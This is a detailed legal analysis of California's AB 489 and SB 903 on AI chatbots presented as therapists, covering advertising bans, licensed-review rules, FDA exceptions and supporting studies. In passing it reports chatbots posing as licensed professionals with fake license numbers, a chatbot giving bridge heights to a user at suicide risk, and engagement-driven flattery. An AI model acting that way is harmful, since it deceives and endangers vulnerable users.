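Under the advisory, psychologists must identify AI-generated content and may not present it as their own judgment. They are also responsible for checking any AI-generated material they use, and the board warns that failing to do so could lead to allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice. These duties seem to come mostly from the profession's general standards, since AB 489 does not require psychologists to check anything.

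### Enforcement since January 2026

No licensing board or prosecutor appears to have publicly brought a case under AB 489 since it took effect on January 1, 2026. That August, the Board of Behavioral Sciences gave examples of AI complaints, all of which concerned human therapists who had used AI rather than chatbots claiming a license. The Medical Board had planned to create a code for tracking AB 489 complaints by the end of January. The code would make complaints easier to count, but the plan does not show that anyone has filed one.

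In August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, CalMatters found the chatbot character named "Psychologist" still available. The title rule seems to apply because the character's name is a protected word and appears in the product itself. But the company could argue that the name does not imply a real license, because a notice tells users to treat the character's messages as fiction.

It is also unclear who is responsible for such a character. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so the company might argue that the user chose the prohibited word. But AB 489 applies to whoever develops or deploys a system that "uses" the word, and the company operates the system that displays the name and generates the replies. A board would have a good case against the company, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

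The Senate privacy committee's April 2026 analysis of SB 903 concluded that AB 489 had made it "crystal clear" that the laws against false license claims apply to AI. It also reported continuing concern that many mental health chatbots operate in a "legal gray area", a description that fits products that offer something like therapy but never mention a license.

The closest comparable case is Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.ai for allowing its characters to pose as licensed medical professionals. One character impersonated a psychiatrist and gave a fake state license number, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026). The same conduct in California would make a strong case under both of AB 489's rules. The suit does not rely on California law, so it will not settle what AB 489 means. It may still show how a court treats the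 company's disclaimers, a subject of growing interest to federal and state authorities, according to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026).

A bill that passed the New York Senate on May 26, 2026 would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling consumers that they are talking to a non-human system, according to Dechert (2026). California's AB 489 has no such provision, so a California company can still argue that its disclaimer corrected any false impression.

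## The ban on advertising chatbots as therapy

SB 903 would have made it illegal to advertise a companion chatbot as therapy, even if the advertisement said that the therapist was a machine. AB 489 forbids an AI system to imply that it is licensed or that a licensed human is providing the care, and a product advertised as an "AI therapist" probably implies neither. The advertising ban in SB 903, in proposed section 4989.84(a) of the Business and Professions Code, applied to the offer of therapy itself. It would not have stopped a company from providing something like therapy under another name, because amendments in June had removed the word "provide".

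### What the ban covered

The enrolled text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, applies the ban to any "individual, corporation, or entity". SB 243 regulates only operators, and AB 489 only those who develop or deploy an AI system. SB 903 did not require the advertiser to run the chatbot, so an influencer paid to promote someone else's app as therapy could also have broken the rule. The ban made no exception for license holders, so it would have covered a psychologist who built a companion chatbot and advertised it as therapy, just as it would have covered a software company.

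The prohibited act was to "advertise or otherwise purport to offer" psychotherapy services. The bill did not define "advertise", but the word ordinarily includes a sponsored post, a website headline or an app store listing. "Purport to offer" is broader and would probably include a welcome screen that users see only after downloading an app.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot's own messages. AB 489 expressly covers an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, but SB 903's ban has no equivalent word. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the ban as covering a chatbot that claims to be a therapist. That reading is sensible because the company decides what software to release, but a company could argue that an unplanned reply during a chat is not its offer of a service.

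"Psychotherapy services" meant services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, so an advertisement that promised to treat depression would have broken the rule even if it never used the word "therapy". The rule would not have covered an advertisement that promised company to lonely people, because loneliness is not a disorder.

The ban's final sentence specified that it covered "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy", so making that claim was probably enough to violate it. Without those words, a company could have argued that the ban did not apply because its product was only conversation software and provided no psychotherapy services. The sentence also used the everyday words "therapist" and "therapy", which California's title protection laws mostly let anyone use.

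The ban did not make clear whether a company could advertise "an AI therapist for everyday stress". Ordinary stress is not a disorder, so the company could argue that it had not offered psychotherapy services and that the final sentence only gave examples of such offers. The more natural reading is that calling the chatbot a therapist broke the rule, whatever words came next.

### How the ban went beyond existing law

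The ban would have applied even if the advertisement was true and no one was confused about whether the therapist was human. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Mental health professionals* (2026) notes that section 17508 of California's Business and Professions Code already prohibits false or misleading advertising claims, including those supposedly based on clinical evidence. A company that invents evidence that its chatbot relieves depression can therefore already face legal action, but SB 903 would have applied equally to a company with good evidence.

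Padilla defended this approach partly by telling the committee on June 16 that research shows AI therapy tools "do more harm than good", according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Business and Professions* (2026). That claim overstates the evidence. The Stanford study he cited found that therapy chatbots may be less effective than human therapists and could contribute to stigma and dangerous responses. It did not compare those harms with the benefits to people who would otherwise get no help, and the small Woebot trial found some benefit.

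Le Ondra Clark Harvey, chief executive of the California Behavioral Health Association, made a better argument to the committee. Licensed professionals answer to licensing boards when they fail to meet standards of care, and AI systems do not. People who see the word "therapy" may reasonably assume that someone is accountable in this way. That concern applies even to a chatbot that works well for most of its users.

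Others besides the state's hospital and medical associations argued that AI therapy was already illegal. The Medical Board of California said in August that under existing law AI may not practice medicine, "including diagnosing and treating a patient". Maria Raine, Adam Raine's mother and a licensed clinical social worker, testified for the bill at the June hearing, saying that it "simply clarifies that AI is not exempt" from the ban on unlicensed therapy.

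Even if they were right, the ban would have made cases easier to prove. To prove unlicensed practice, a board has to show that a company practiced a profession through software, and no California court seems to have decided whether a company can do that. Under SB 903, the board could have pointed to an advertisement instead.

### From a ban on unlicensed therapy to a ban on advertising

SB 903 began as a much broader bill. Padilla had tried a more cautious approach in 2025 with SB 579, which would have created a working group on AI in mental health treatment, but that bill did not advance. For SB 903 he borrowed from a 2025 Illinois law that prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Mental Health Professionals* (2026) reproduces both texts, and the wording of their main prohibitions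 is almost identical.

The table shows how the prohibition changed.

| Version | Prohibited acts | Services covered | Exception for licensed professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Providing, advertising or offering | Therapy or psychotherapy, including through AI | Yes, if they conduct the services |
| April 7 | Providing, advertising or offering | Psychotherapy, including through AI | Yes, if they conduct the services |
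| June 8 | Advertising or purporting to offer | Psychotherapy through companion chatbots, a term the bill did not define | None |
| July 2 to enrolled text | Advertising or purporting to offer | Psychotherapy through companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them | None |

The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026) explained that the April version was meant to reach those providing "therapy" without "an actual trained professional involved". The companion app in the Fresno example would likely have violated that version, because no licensed professional took part in its diagnosis or exercises.

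Once the June amendments removed "provide", the app could have done the same things without breaking the ban, as long as nobody advertised it as treatment. SB 1119 will close much of this gap for children from July 2027, but the gap would have remained for adults.

The June text also no longer covered software other than companion chatbots. The April version would have applied to a program that offered "AI psychotherapy" through questionnaires and fixed replies, but the later versions might not have. The June text also narrowed the definition of psychotherapy services. The April definition had included services to "improve" a person's condition, which might have covered an app that promised to make people with depression feel better without claiming to treat them.

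The ban became stricter in one respect. The April version allowed a psychologist to advertise an AI-assisted service if the psychologist conducted it. The June version dropped that exception, so nobody could advertise therapy through a companion chatbot, even if a professional closely supervised it. The change may have been accidental, since it resulted from replacing the old rule with a new one.

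Padilla told the June hearing that recent amendments reflected conversations with stakeholders, but he did not explain this change. Some later descriptions of the bill did not reflect it. In the Assembly committee's July 1 analysis, two of the sponsors still described a ban on "providing" psychotherapy without a license. The Medical Board's August summary included "provide" in the companion chatbot rule, although the bill's text did not. A week after the bill passed, Vargas (2026) reported in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* that the bill would prevent companion chatbots from "advertising or providing psychotherapy".

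These descriptions may be closer to the bill's overall effect than to the wording of the ban. In July, the Assembly committee worried that the bill seemed to let companies hand psychotherapy over to AI entirely, so it added section 4989.83(a), which allowed anyone who "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services" to use AI only for administrative or supplementary support. The final version exempted uses permitted by section 4989.84. A licensing board could have argued that the Fresno app provides psychotherapy services, whatever its advertisements call them. The company would probably have replied that it offers wellness support and that the Legislature wrote section 4989.83(a) for clinics and practices. The text gives some support to both arguments.

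Nevada avoids the problem by addressing claims and conduct separately. Its AB 406, in effect since July 1, 2025, prohibits AI providers from representing that a system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care. It also prohibits programming a system to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice. California's advertising ban matched only the first prohibition and applied only to companion chatbots.

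### Apps sold as AI therapists

The ban would have worked best against apps that advertise themselves as therapists. At the June hearing, Padilla quoted one tagline that offered "AI therapy in your pocket" and another that promised a 24-hour AI therapist "always at your fingertips". Both plainly describe the chatbot as a therapist or as providing therapy. Apps sold as "pocket therapists", which CalMatters also described, would have risked violating the ban for the same reason. Those sold as "AI coaches" would have been at less risk, because coaching is not necessarily treatment.

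The sponsors and the Office of Senator Steve Padilla named five products that they said companies were advertising or offering as "AI Therapists": Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and Abby. If these are companion chatbots, several of them would have needed more than a new slogan:

- **Abby** uses the full name "Abby-Your AI Therapist", which makes the prohibited claim by itself.
- **TherapistGPT** also has "therapist" in its name. The company could argue that a brand name isn't a description, but most users would take this one as a description.
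- **TherapyAI** suggests that the AI provides therapy, which is the other claim that the ban's final sentence prohibits.
- **Therabot** is less clear, because the name hints at therapy without using the word.
- **Wysa** has a name that claims nothing, so its position would have depended on its advertising and on how its chatbot works.

Official descriptions of Wysa conflict. In April, the Senate business committee grouped it with scripted apps that "do not make medical claims". In July, the Assembly privacy committee wrote that Wysa's makers designed it to deliver clinical cognitive behavioral therapy, with human help and AI support between sessions. The sponsors listed it among the "AI Therapists". Wysa may have had little to change if the Senate committee was right. But if its advertisements promised therapy, the company would have had to rewrite them, unless Wysa's scripted replies kept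 it outside the definition of a companion chatbot.

The ban could have affected even companies with modest aims, such as the maker of a product called AI Powered Therapist. Stephanie Levitt, a licensed therapist who co-founded the company, told Vargas that the platform helps people between therapy sessions and does not replace a therapist. Its tools help users work through worrying thoughts and interpret stressful text messages, and it has guidelines for recognizing when someone may need more help.

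Levitt's license would not have protected the company, because the ban had no exception for professionals. Her explanation that the product doesn't replace a therapist might not have helped either, since the name seems to imply that the software is one. The company's best defense would probably have been that its tools are not companion chatbots, because a tool that interprets a single text message may not be able to sustain a relationship with its user. The company could also have argued that the name refers to a human therapist who uses AI, though that reading is less natural.

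### A character named "Psychologist"

The chatbot character that CalMatters found in August is harder to judge than these apps. It is named "Psychologist" and replies to anxious or sad messages with questions, advice and reassurance. It also describes its own gestures in italics, such as a softening expression. It is probably a companion chatbot, because its software can carry on a personal conversation. A psychologist is a kind of therapist, so the name comes close to the claim that SB 903 prohibited.

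The on-screen notice's statement that the character "is A.I. and not a real person" would have made no difference, because the ban applied to chatbots openly presented as AI therapists. Its instruction to treat everything the character says "as fiction" could have mattered, because a company that presents a character as fiction can argue that it does not purport to offer treatment. Character.ai also pointed to its disclaimers when Vox (2025) asked about a psychologist character on its service.

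That defense would be weaker if the character behaved like a therapist toward someone in real distress. In a chat that Vox reviewed, a user wrote "My parents are abusive", and the character replied that it was glad the user trusted it enough to share this. But the ban depended on what the company purported to offer, and the character did not say in this reply that the company was offering treatment.

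It would also have been unclear who was responsible for a character created by a user. The user is an "individual" and chose the name, so the ban, read literally, might have applied to a hobbyist who published the character for free. The Legislature seems unlikely to have wanted boards to pursue such people. The platform would have been a more sensible target, especially if it recommended the character to people searching for help.

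AB 489 may be the stronger law against this character, because a board using that law's title rule would not need to show that anyone was offering therapy. SB 903 would have added more for a character named "Therapist".

### Scripted exercise apps

Some mental health apps allow only limited conversation. The Senate business committee described apps in which users choose from set replies, and others in which they can type freely but the software can't interpret the feelings in what they write. More open-ended apps base their replies on what the user says.

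Suppose an app greets people with panic attacks by name, asks them to tap a face that matches their mood, and leads them through a fixed series of breathing and thinking exercises. It probably does not give "adaptive, human-like responses", and it could hardly meet anyone's social needs. The company could have advertised the app as "therapy for panic disorder" without violating SB 903's ban, while a competitor with a more conversational chatbot could not have done the same.

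One argument for treating the two products differently is that a scripted app may be safer to use. The Senate committee considered such an app unlikely to say anything dangerous if licensed professionals had checked its replies. A chatbot that composes its own replies is less predictable. But advertisements for the two might be equally misleading. The April version would have applied to both, provided that the scripted app counted as AI.

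The scripted app's maker might still have broken the older licensing laws by promising to treat panic disorder. It might also have been subject to SB 903's other rules if it provided psychotherapy services.

### Chatbots with federal clearance

SB 903 made an exception for chatbots cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only in its review requirement, not in its advertising ban.

A clinic could therefore have used a cleared companion chatbot to treat depression but could not have advertised therapy through the chatbot. It could probably have advertised its human therapists and mentioned that they use an FDA-cleared program between visits, because the therapists would be providing the therapy. But "purport to offer" covered more than public advertising. Read literally, it might have stopped a psychologist from telling a patient in the office, "This program will give you therapy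 between our sessions." A court would probably have looked for a way to avoid that result.

The June 8 version did not have this problem, because it exempted cleared AI tools from the whole bill when people used them as approved. The Assembly privacy committee had that exemption deleted in July because, it said, the exemption left the narrower one for chatbots that communicate with patients with no effect. The committee did not mention advertising in its explanation, so it may not have intended to change the ban.

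The problem might not have arisen often, because some cleared programs may be too limited to be companion chatbots and clearance can be hard to get. The Assembly committee attributed the end of Woebot's consumer app partly to problems with the FDA's rules on marketing authorization. But a company that had obtained clearance could fairly have complained that it couldn't advertise what the FDA had cleared its product to do.

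### Self-help, wellness and the reworded advertisement

SB 903 exempted "self-help materials and educational resources" that were available to the public and did not purport to offer psychotherapy services. A workbook on managing worry or videos about depression would have qualified, but an app that a clinic gave only to its own patients would not have, because it was not available to the public. It was unclear whether "materials" could include a chatbot that adapts to its user.

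The exemption made almost no difference to the advertising ban, because it covered only products that did not purport to offer psychotherapy, and those products did not violate the ban anyway. The exemption mattered for the rest of the bill, including the review requirement. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had asked Padilla to consider expressly permitting apps that help clients practice skills from cognitive behavioral therapy alongside treatment. In August, its staff thought the bill still had not addressed this concern, unless such apps counted as self-help materials.

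The bill excluded education and guidance that promote "overall health and well-being" from its definition of psychotherapeutic communication, as long as their purpose was not to diagnose or treat a specific disorder or concern. The advertising ban did not use that definition, but it covered only offers to diagnose or treat a disorder, or claims to be a therapist or provide therapy, so it would usually not have applied to advertisements for general wellness.

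A seller could have taken advantage of this without changing its product. The table shows how four advertisements for the same companion chatbot might have fared.

| Advertisement | AB 489 | SB 903's advertising ban |
|---|---|---|
| "AI therapy in your pocket" | Probably legal: it uses no protected title and does not suggest a human | Illegal: it claims to provide therapy |
| "Treats depression through conversation" | Probably legal, for the same reasons | Illegal: it offers to treat a disorder |
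| "An AI coach for anxious days" | Probably legal | Arguable: anxiety can be an ordinary feeling or a disorder |
| "Build calmer habits with a chatbot that remembers you" | Legal | Probably legal: it promises only general wellness |

Sellers would have had difficulty mentioning cognitive behavioral therapy, because the method has "therapy" in its name and Padilla included claims to specialize in it among the marketing he wanted to stop. An advertisement with the line "Our chatbot provides cognitive behavioral therapy" would have broken the rule, but "Includes exercises based on cognitive behavioral techniques" might not have, since a self-help book could carry the same description. A cautious company would have avoided naming a disorder in the same sentence.

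The ban did not excuse a company that called its chatbot an "AI therapist" in large type and added in small type that it was no substitute for therapy. Choosing words carefully would have been more useful than adding a disclaimer, since a company that never used the word "therapist" would hardly have needed one.

Rewording the advertising would have made people looking for a therapist less likely to choose a chatbot by mistake, and companies would have lost a word that attracts customers. But a person who downloaded the app for "calmer habits" could still have received the same diagnosis and exercises as before.

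The ban also would not have changed how the chatbots behave. Jodi Halpern, a professor of bioethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that companies try to maximize engagement, partly through "manipulative tactics" such as praise and agreement. A chatbot sold as a wellness coach instead of a therapist could still use those tactics.

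## The requirement of review by a licensed professional

Under SB 903, a clinic or telehealth company would have needed a licensed professional's approval for most uses of AI closely related to a patient's treatment. It could still have used AI freely for paperwork.

### Support tasks

Proposed section 4989.83(a) would have let psychotherapy providers use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, except where the rules on licensed review allowed more. In the enrolled text that GovBuddy reproduces, administrative support includes scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping records and progress notes, analyzing data on a patient's progress, finding referrals, and using other documentation or workflow tools.

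Neither kind of support could involve psychotherapeutic communication. AI could have reminded a patient about her appointment, but a message asking whether her breathing exercises had reduced her panic attacks would have gone beyond support because its purpose is treatment.

The bill expressly required a licensed professional's review for only one supplementary task, the analysis of progress data. In May, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences had suggested that Padilla consider requiring it for all of them, including progress notes. Psychiatrists use AI most often for notes, and more than a quarter of the American Psychiatric Association members in a survey cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did so. Even without a review requirement for notes, a therapist who never read her AI-written notes could have violated the bill, which made her responsible for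 using AI in a "clinically appropriate" way.

### The five acts that needed approval

Section 4989.84(b) listed five things that nobody could allow AI to do "without review and approval by a licensed professional", when using it in connection with psychotherapy services or with triage or screening:

- make therapeutic decisions, such as ending a course of treatment;
- interact directly with patients in any psychotherapeutic communication;
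- produce diagnoses, treatment plans, assessment results or recommendations about therapy;
- identify a person's emotions or mental state;
- carry out triage or screening, which means assessing someone's symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy, or what kind or level of it.

The reviewer did not have to be the patient's own therapist. The June version had required "the licensed professional" to approve treatment plans, and the July version changed "the" to "a". A telehealth company could therefore have hired a central team to approve AI-generated plans for patients the team never met. The bill set no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases one person could approve in a day.

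### The exception for cleared chatbots

A chatbot could have conducted therapeutic conversations without a professional's approval if the FDA had approved or cleared it "for that use" and it complied with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law.

This exception covered only conversation. Therapeutic decisions and emotion detection still needed approval. A cleared chatbot might have been making a therapeutic decision when it picked the next exercise for a depressed patient, and detecting emotions when it answered sad messages differently from angry ones. Read strictly, the exception would have been of little use for any chatbot that adapted to its patient. A court could have avoided that result by treating such choices as part of the conversation that the FDA had cleared.

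The exception that survived also left a possible gap, because it mentions only FDA approval and clearance. The FDA "clears" devices that resemble ones already on the market and "approves" the riskiest ones, but it has a separate process for authorizing new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A first-of-its-kind therapy chatbot might well go through that process. A broader exemption in the June text had covered tools that the FDA had "cleared, authorized, or approved".

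### Three uses that needed no approval

The final version also listed three uses of AI that it neither prohibited nor subjected to licensed review. AI could:

- respond to a person's "articulated expression of serious mental health concerns" by recommending that they talk to a licensed professional about whether they need psychotherapy;
- give someone a standardized screening questionnaire, score it by the questionnaire's own rules, and send the answers and score to a licensed professional;
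- schedule, confirm or cancel appointments, send reminders, and give practical information before a visit.

The bill let AI score questionnaires but barred it from using the score to "assess, evaluate, advise, inform, or make any decision" about a person's condition or need for care. On the PHQ-9, a common questionnaire, patients rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 to 3. AI could have added up a patient's ratings and sent the total of 21 to a therapist, but it could not have told the patient that 21 indicates severe depression or moved the patient up a waiting list because of the score.

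### Approving a live conversation

A therapist can easily approve a document such as a draft treatment plan by reading, correcting and signing it before anyone acts on it. A conversation has no pause for this kind of review, and the bill did not define "review and approval". The table shows four arrangements that a clinic might have tried.

| What the professional does | Fit with the bill's wording | Practical effect |
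|---|---|---|
| Approves each message before the patient sees it | Strong, although the AI is then hardly interacting "directly" | The professional must be present throughout, so the chatbot saves little time |
| Approves the chatbot for a particular patient in advance | Arguable: this approves a tool, not what it tells the patient | One signature could cover months of conversation |
| Watches the chat live and can interrupt | Arguable: the review is real, but approval is only implied | One professional could supervise several chats |
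| Reads the transcript afterwards | Weak: the professional can no longer refuse | Corrections come after the patient has read the mistake |

The bill's wording on timing was inconsistent. The rule on the five acts required "review and approval", while the list of permitted uses exempted those uses from "prior review and approval". A company could have argued that the Legislature deliberately left "prior" out of the main rule, since it used the word elsewhere. The better reading is probably that approval had to come first, because the rule concerned what a clinic may "allow" AI to do, and later approval would come too late to prevent the act.

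The bill is less clear on whether one approval in advance would have been enough. If a therapist could authorize a chatbot once and then let it talk with a patient unsupervised, few companies would have needed the FDA exception, which suggests the Legislature had closer supervision in mind. A cautious clinic would probably have kept uncleared chatbots out of therapeutic conversations, at least until a licensing board adopted rules on the subject, as the bill allowed. A 2024 California law on AI-written patient messages is somewhat clearer, because it waives its disclaimer for messages that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed".

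### Evidence from supervised chatbots

The timing of review also affects how strongly the research supports therapy chatbots. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, one of the products that SB 903's sponsors named as "AI Therapists". The trial enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

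Among participants with depression, symptom scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 scale fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The Therabot group also improved more on anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. These are good results, but a comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist or how much of the benefit came from having something to talk to.

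Clinicians and researchers also read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial is therefore evidence for a chatbot that people monitor. SB 903 exempted academic research that followed the usual ethics and privacy rules, so a similar trial could have gone ahead in California. A clinic that used the same arrangement for ordinary patients would have risked violating the bill, because its staff would not have approved the messages before they were sent.

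Some evidence supports using AI between sessions with a human therapist. The Assembly committee cited a study of Wysa in which users were three times more likely to complete therapy sessions if they used its AI tools in between. The study evaluated an existing service for health care workers, so the most motivated users may have both used the tools more and completed more sessions.

The Stanford study that Padilla cited illustrates the danger of late review. Researchers told therapy chatbots that they had just lost their job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters. One chatbot gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. A therapist who read the transcript the next day would have recognized the suicide risk, but possibly too late to help.

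### How Illinois's ban became California's review rule

SB 903 shares its formal name, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, with the 2025 Illinois law that Padilla used as a model. The Medical Board of California quotes an article by Szoke, Pridgen and Held that calls the Illinois act the first state law to explicitly define and regulate AI in psychotherapy. Illinois bans most of the acts on California's list and permits only one of them on the condition of professional review. California started from a similar position but later moved away from it.

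| What AI does | Illinois act | SB 903 on June 8 | SB 903 from July 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes therapeutic decisions | Banned if "independent" | Banned if "independent" | Allowed with licensed review |
| Conducts therapeutic conversations | Banned | Banned unless FDA-approved and HIPAA-compliant | Allowed with licensed review, or if FDA-approved or cleared and HIPAA-compliant |
| Generates recommendations or treatment plans | Allowed with licensed review | Allowed with licensed review | Allowed with licensed review |
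| Detects emotions or mental states | Banned | Banned | Allowed with licensed review |
| Performs triage or screening | Not listed | Banned | Allowed with licensed review |

On the recommendation of the Assembly privacy committee, the July 2 amendments applied the phrase "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to the whole list. Most of the uses that had been banned were now allowed with that review and approval. The amendments also deleted the word "independent", so that every therapeutic decision by AI needed approval. Under the bill as it stood in June, a clinic could have argued that a decision was not independent if a therapist had chosen the software and set its limits.

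The committee also removed the broader FDA exemption. An FDA-cleared program that sorted patients by urgency would have been exempt in June but subject to review by a licensed professional in July. The FDA exception for conversation had been much looser in April. According to the Senate privacy committee, software then qualified if it complied with HIPAA and was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. A company could have met that test without asking the FDA to review its product.

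The July text contradicted itself. One section limited AI to support tasks, which by definition excluded therapeutic conversation, while the next allowed such conversation with approval or FDA clearance. The August 21 amendments fixed this by making the first section subject to the second. They also added the three permitted uses, protected professionals whose employers required them to use a noncompliant tool, and made the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs responsible for assigning cases when it was unclear which board had jurisdiction.

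Szoke, Pridgen and Held had identified three uses that the Illinois act left in doubt: AI-generated session summaries, education about mental health, and software that flags patients at risk. SB 903 partly resolved these doubts. Summaries would probably have counted as record-keeping, a support task. General wellness education was not psychotherapeutic communication, though a lesson written to treat one patient's phobia could have been. Risk flags would probably have needed approval, because they detect a mental state or rank a patient's urgency.

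Legislators had little evidence about how the Illinois rules worked in practice. The Medical Board asked for any available studies of the law's effects and wondered whether enough time had passed to assess those effects, according to a Senate business committee analysis.

### California's existing rule for insurers

California already had one law requiring a clinician to make a decision that AI might otherwise make. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI when reviewing whether a treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved may make that decision, after considering the recommendation of the patient's own provider and the patient's history and circumstances.

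SB 1120 is stricter than SB 903 about the reviewer, because it requires the insurer's clinician to make the decision and know the relevant field. Under SB 903, the reviewer would only have had to approve the AI's decision. Its review requirement would not have prevented a social work intern from approving a plan for treating schizophrenia, although other laws limit what interns may do.

SB 1120 is also looser because its ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer's software can approve a request for treatment immediately. SB 903 made no such distinction. AI would have needed approval both to tell a patient that she could wait two months and to move her to the front of the line.

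Insurance decisions also suit a review requirement better. A clinician can study the file on a treatment request before answering it, whereas several of the acts on SB 903's list happen continuously during care.

### A clinic's intake bot

Under the final text, an AI intake bot on a clinic's website would not have needed approval to add up the PHQ-9 score of someone seeking an appointment, send the score to the clinic's therapists and offer the person an appointment.

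The ninth question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, and the man answered "nearly every day". The bot could have sent that answer to a therapist at once, but marking it as urgent or giving him an earlier appointment would have been a decision about urgency, which needed a professional's approval. If no one was on duty until morning, his answers might have waited in the same list as everyone else's. The clinic could have avoided this by paying someone to be on call, or perhaps by having a professional approve in advance a fixed rule that any such answer triggers a phone call.

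If the man also typed that he could not go on, the bot could have recommended that he talk to a licensed professional. It is less clear whether it could have given him the number of a crisis line, because the permitted use mentions only licensed professionals. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to make that kind of referral. Teladoc had complained of a conflict between the two laws when SB 903 still banned emotion detection outright. The final text reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The sensible reading is that a clinic could always have followed SB 243, but the bill would have been better if it had said so explicitly.

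Under the bill's definition, an AI system has to "infer" how to produce its output. A web form that follows fixed rules, such as sending every score above 15 to a psychiatrist, may not infer anything. If so, the bill would have required licensed review when a more sophisticated program ranked patients, but not when the form did.

That uncertainty affects a dispute over an online tool that Kaiser Permanente uses to screen patients for anxiety and depression. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, one of the bill's sponsors, has filed a complaint about the tool with state regulators. Patients answer multiple-choice questions, and the tool immediately recommends care. The union argues that this is too fast for a licensed professional to have read the answers. Kaiser told CalMatters that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity".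 CalMatters found it unclear whether SB 903 would have applied. It probably would have if AI generated the recommendations, because the bill's definition of triage includes choosing a patient's level of care.

### Software that drafts a diagnosis

A therapist types her notes after a session. Software reads them, suggests a diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder and drafts a treatment plan. She changes one goal and signs the plan. The review requirement fits this situation best. So's description of the bill as requiring a licensed professional to "validate" AI-generated advice is accurate for this case.

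The software could have generated the draft before the licensed professional saw it without violating the rule, since she would otherwise have had nothing to review. The clinic would have broken the rule if the software had sent its diagnosis to the patient or an insurer before she approved it. Progress notes had no express review requirement, but many contain an assessment or a diagnosis, and she would have had to approve those parts.

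The larger question is whether she would notice mistakes before giving her approval. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier, McCoy and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with depression. Software recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, judged against an expert consensus. Wrong recommendations made their choices worse when the software added a short, easily understood explanation.

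A larger experiment on physical illness had a similar result. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73 percent of cases correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with help from an ordinary AI model, but fell by about 11 points with a deliberately biased one. Explanations of the biased model's reasoning did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

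Neither experiment tested therapists with their own patients, whom they know far better than a reader knows a written case. Even so, both suggest that reviewers often accept bad suggestions they would not have made themselves. SB 903 would have made someone accountable for each diagnosis, but it would have done less to ensure that the diagnosis was right, because it did not require reviewers to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

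### Emotion detection on video visits

Some software is designed to read emotions from a person's face or voice. During a video session, it might show the therapist a label, such as "sadness increasing", beside the patient's picture. The software would have detected an emotion before anyone could approve the label. If "review and approval" meant approval beforehand, the therapist could have approved only the use of the software in general.

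A more workable interpretation is that the label is a draft, which the therapist reviews by comparing it with what she sees and approves by relying on it. Under this interpretation, the clinic could have shown labels to therapists but not sent them directly to patients, supervisors or insurers. The text does not clearly support or exclude this interpretation.

The Medical Board told legislators that the original ban on detecting emotions was unclear and might be unnecessary, given the other restrictions. The board had a point, because AI output that affects treatment is usually a recommendation, an assessment result or a therapeutic decision, and the bill already covered all of those. The telehealth group ATA Action argued that tools that detect emotions help therapists check on patients between sessions and follow their moods over time. The July amendments partly met that objection, because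 they would have let a therapist use a mood-tracking tool if she reviewed its results.

"Mental states" is also very broad. A journaling app arguably detects one when it registers that a patient has written about hopelessness three days in a row, as does almost any chatbot that gives a sympathetic reply to "I'm miserable."

### A general chatbot that comforts someone at night

The review requirement in SB 903 applied only in connection with psychotherapy services or with triage or screening. The bill would therefore have allowed a general chatbot to respond to a grieving user without a therapist's approval. For example, if a woman who could not sleep two weeks after her father's death wrote that she felt empty, the chatbot could have told her that grief can feel that way, asked what he was like and suggested that she call her sister in the morning.

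Comforting a grieving person is not a service "provided to diagnose or treat" a disorder, and grief is not in itself a disorder. The April version of SB 903 came closer to covering such conversations. It defined psychotherapeutic communication to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. Later amendments deleted that example.

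The answer is less certain if the chatbot tells her that she has major depression and starts her on a course of cognitive behavioral therapy. The company could argue that it provides a general assistant, which people also use for recipes and homework, and that it does not provide the service "to" treat anyone. A licensing board could answer that the test is what the service does for this user. The company probably has the better argument as long as it does not design or promote the chatbot for mental health. If it added a "depression program" written by its own clinicians, the board's argument would be much stronger.

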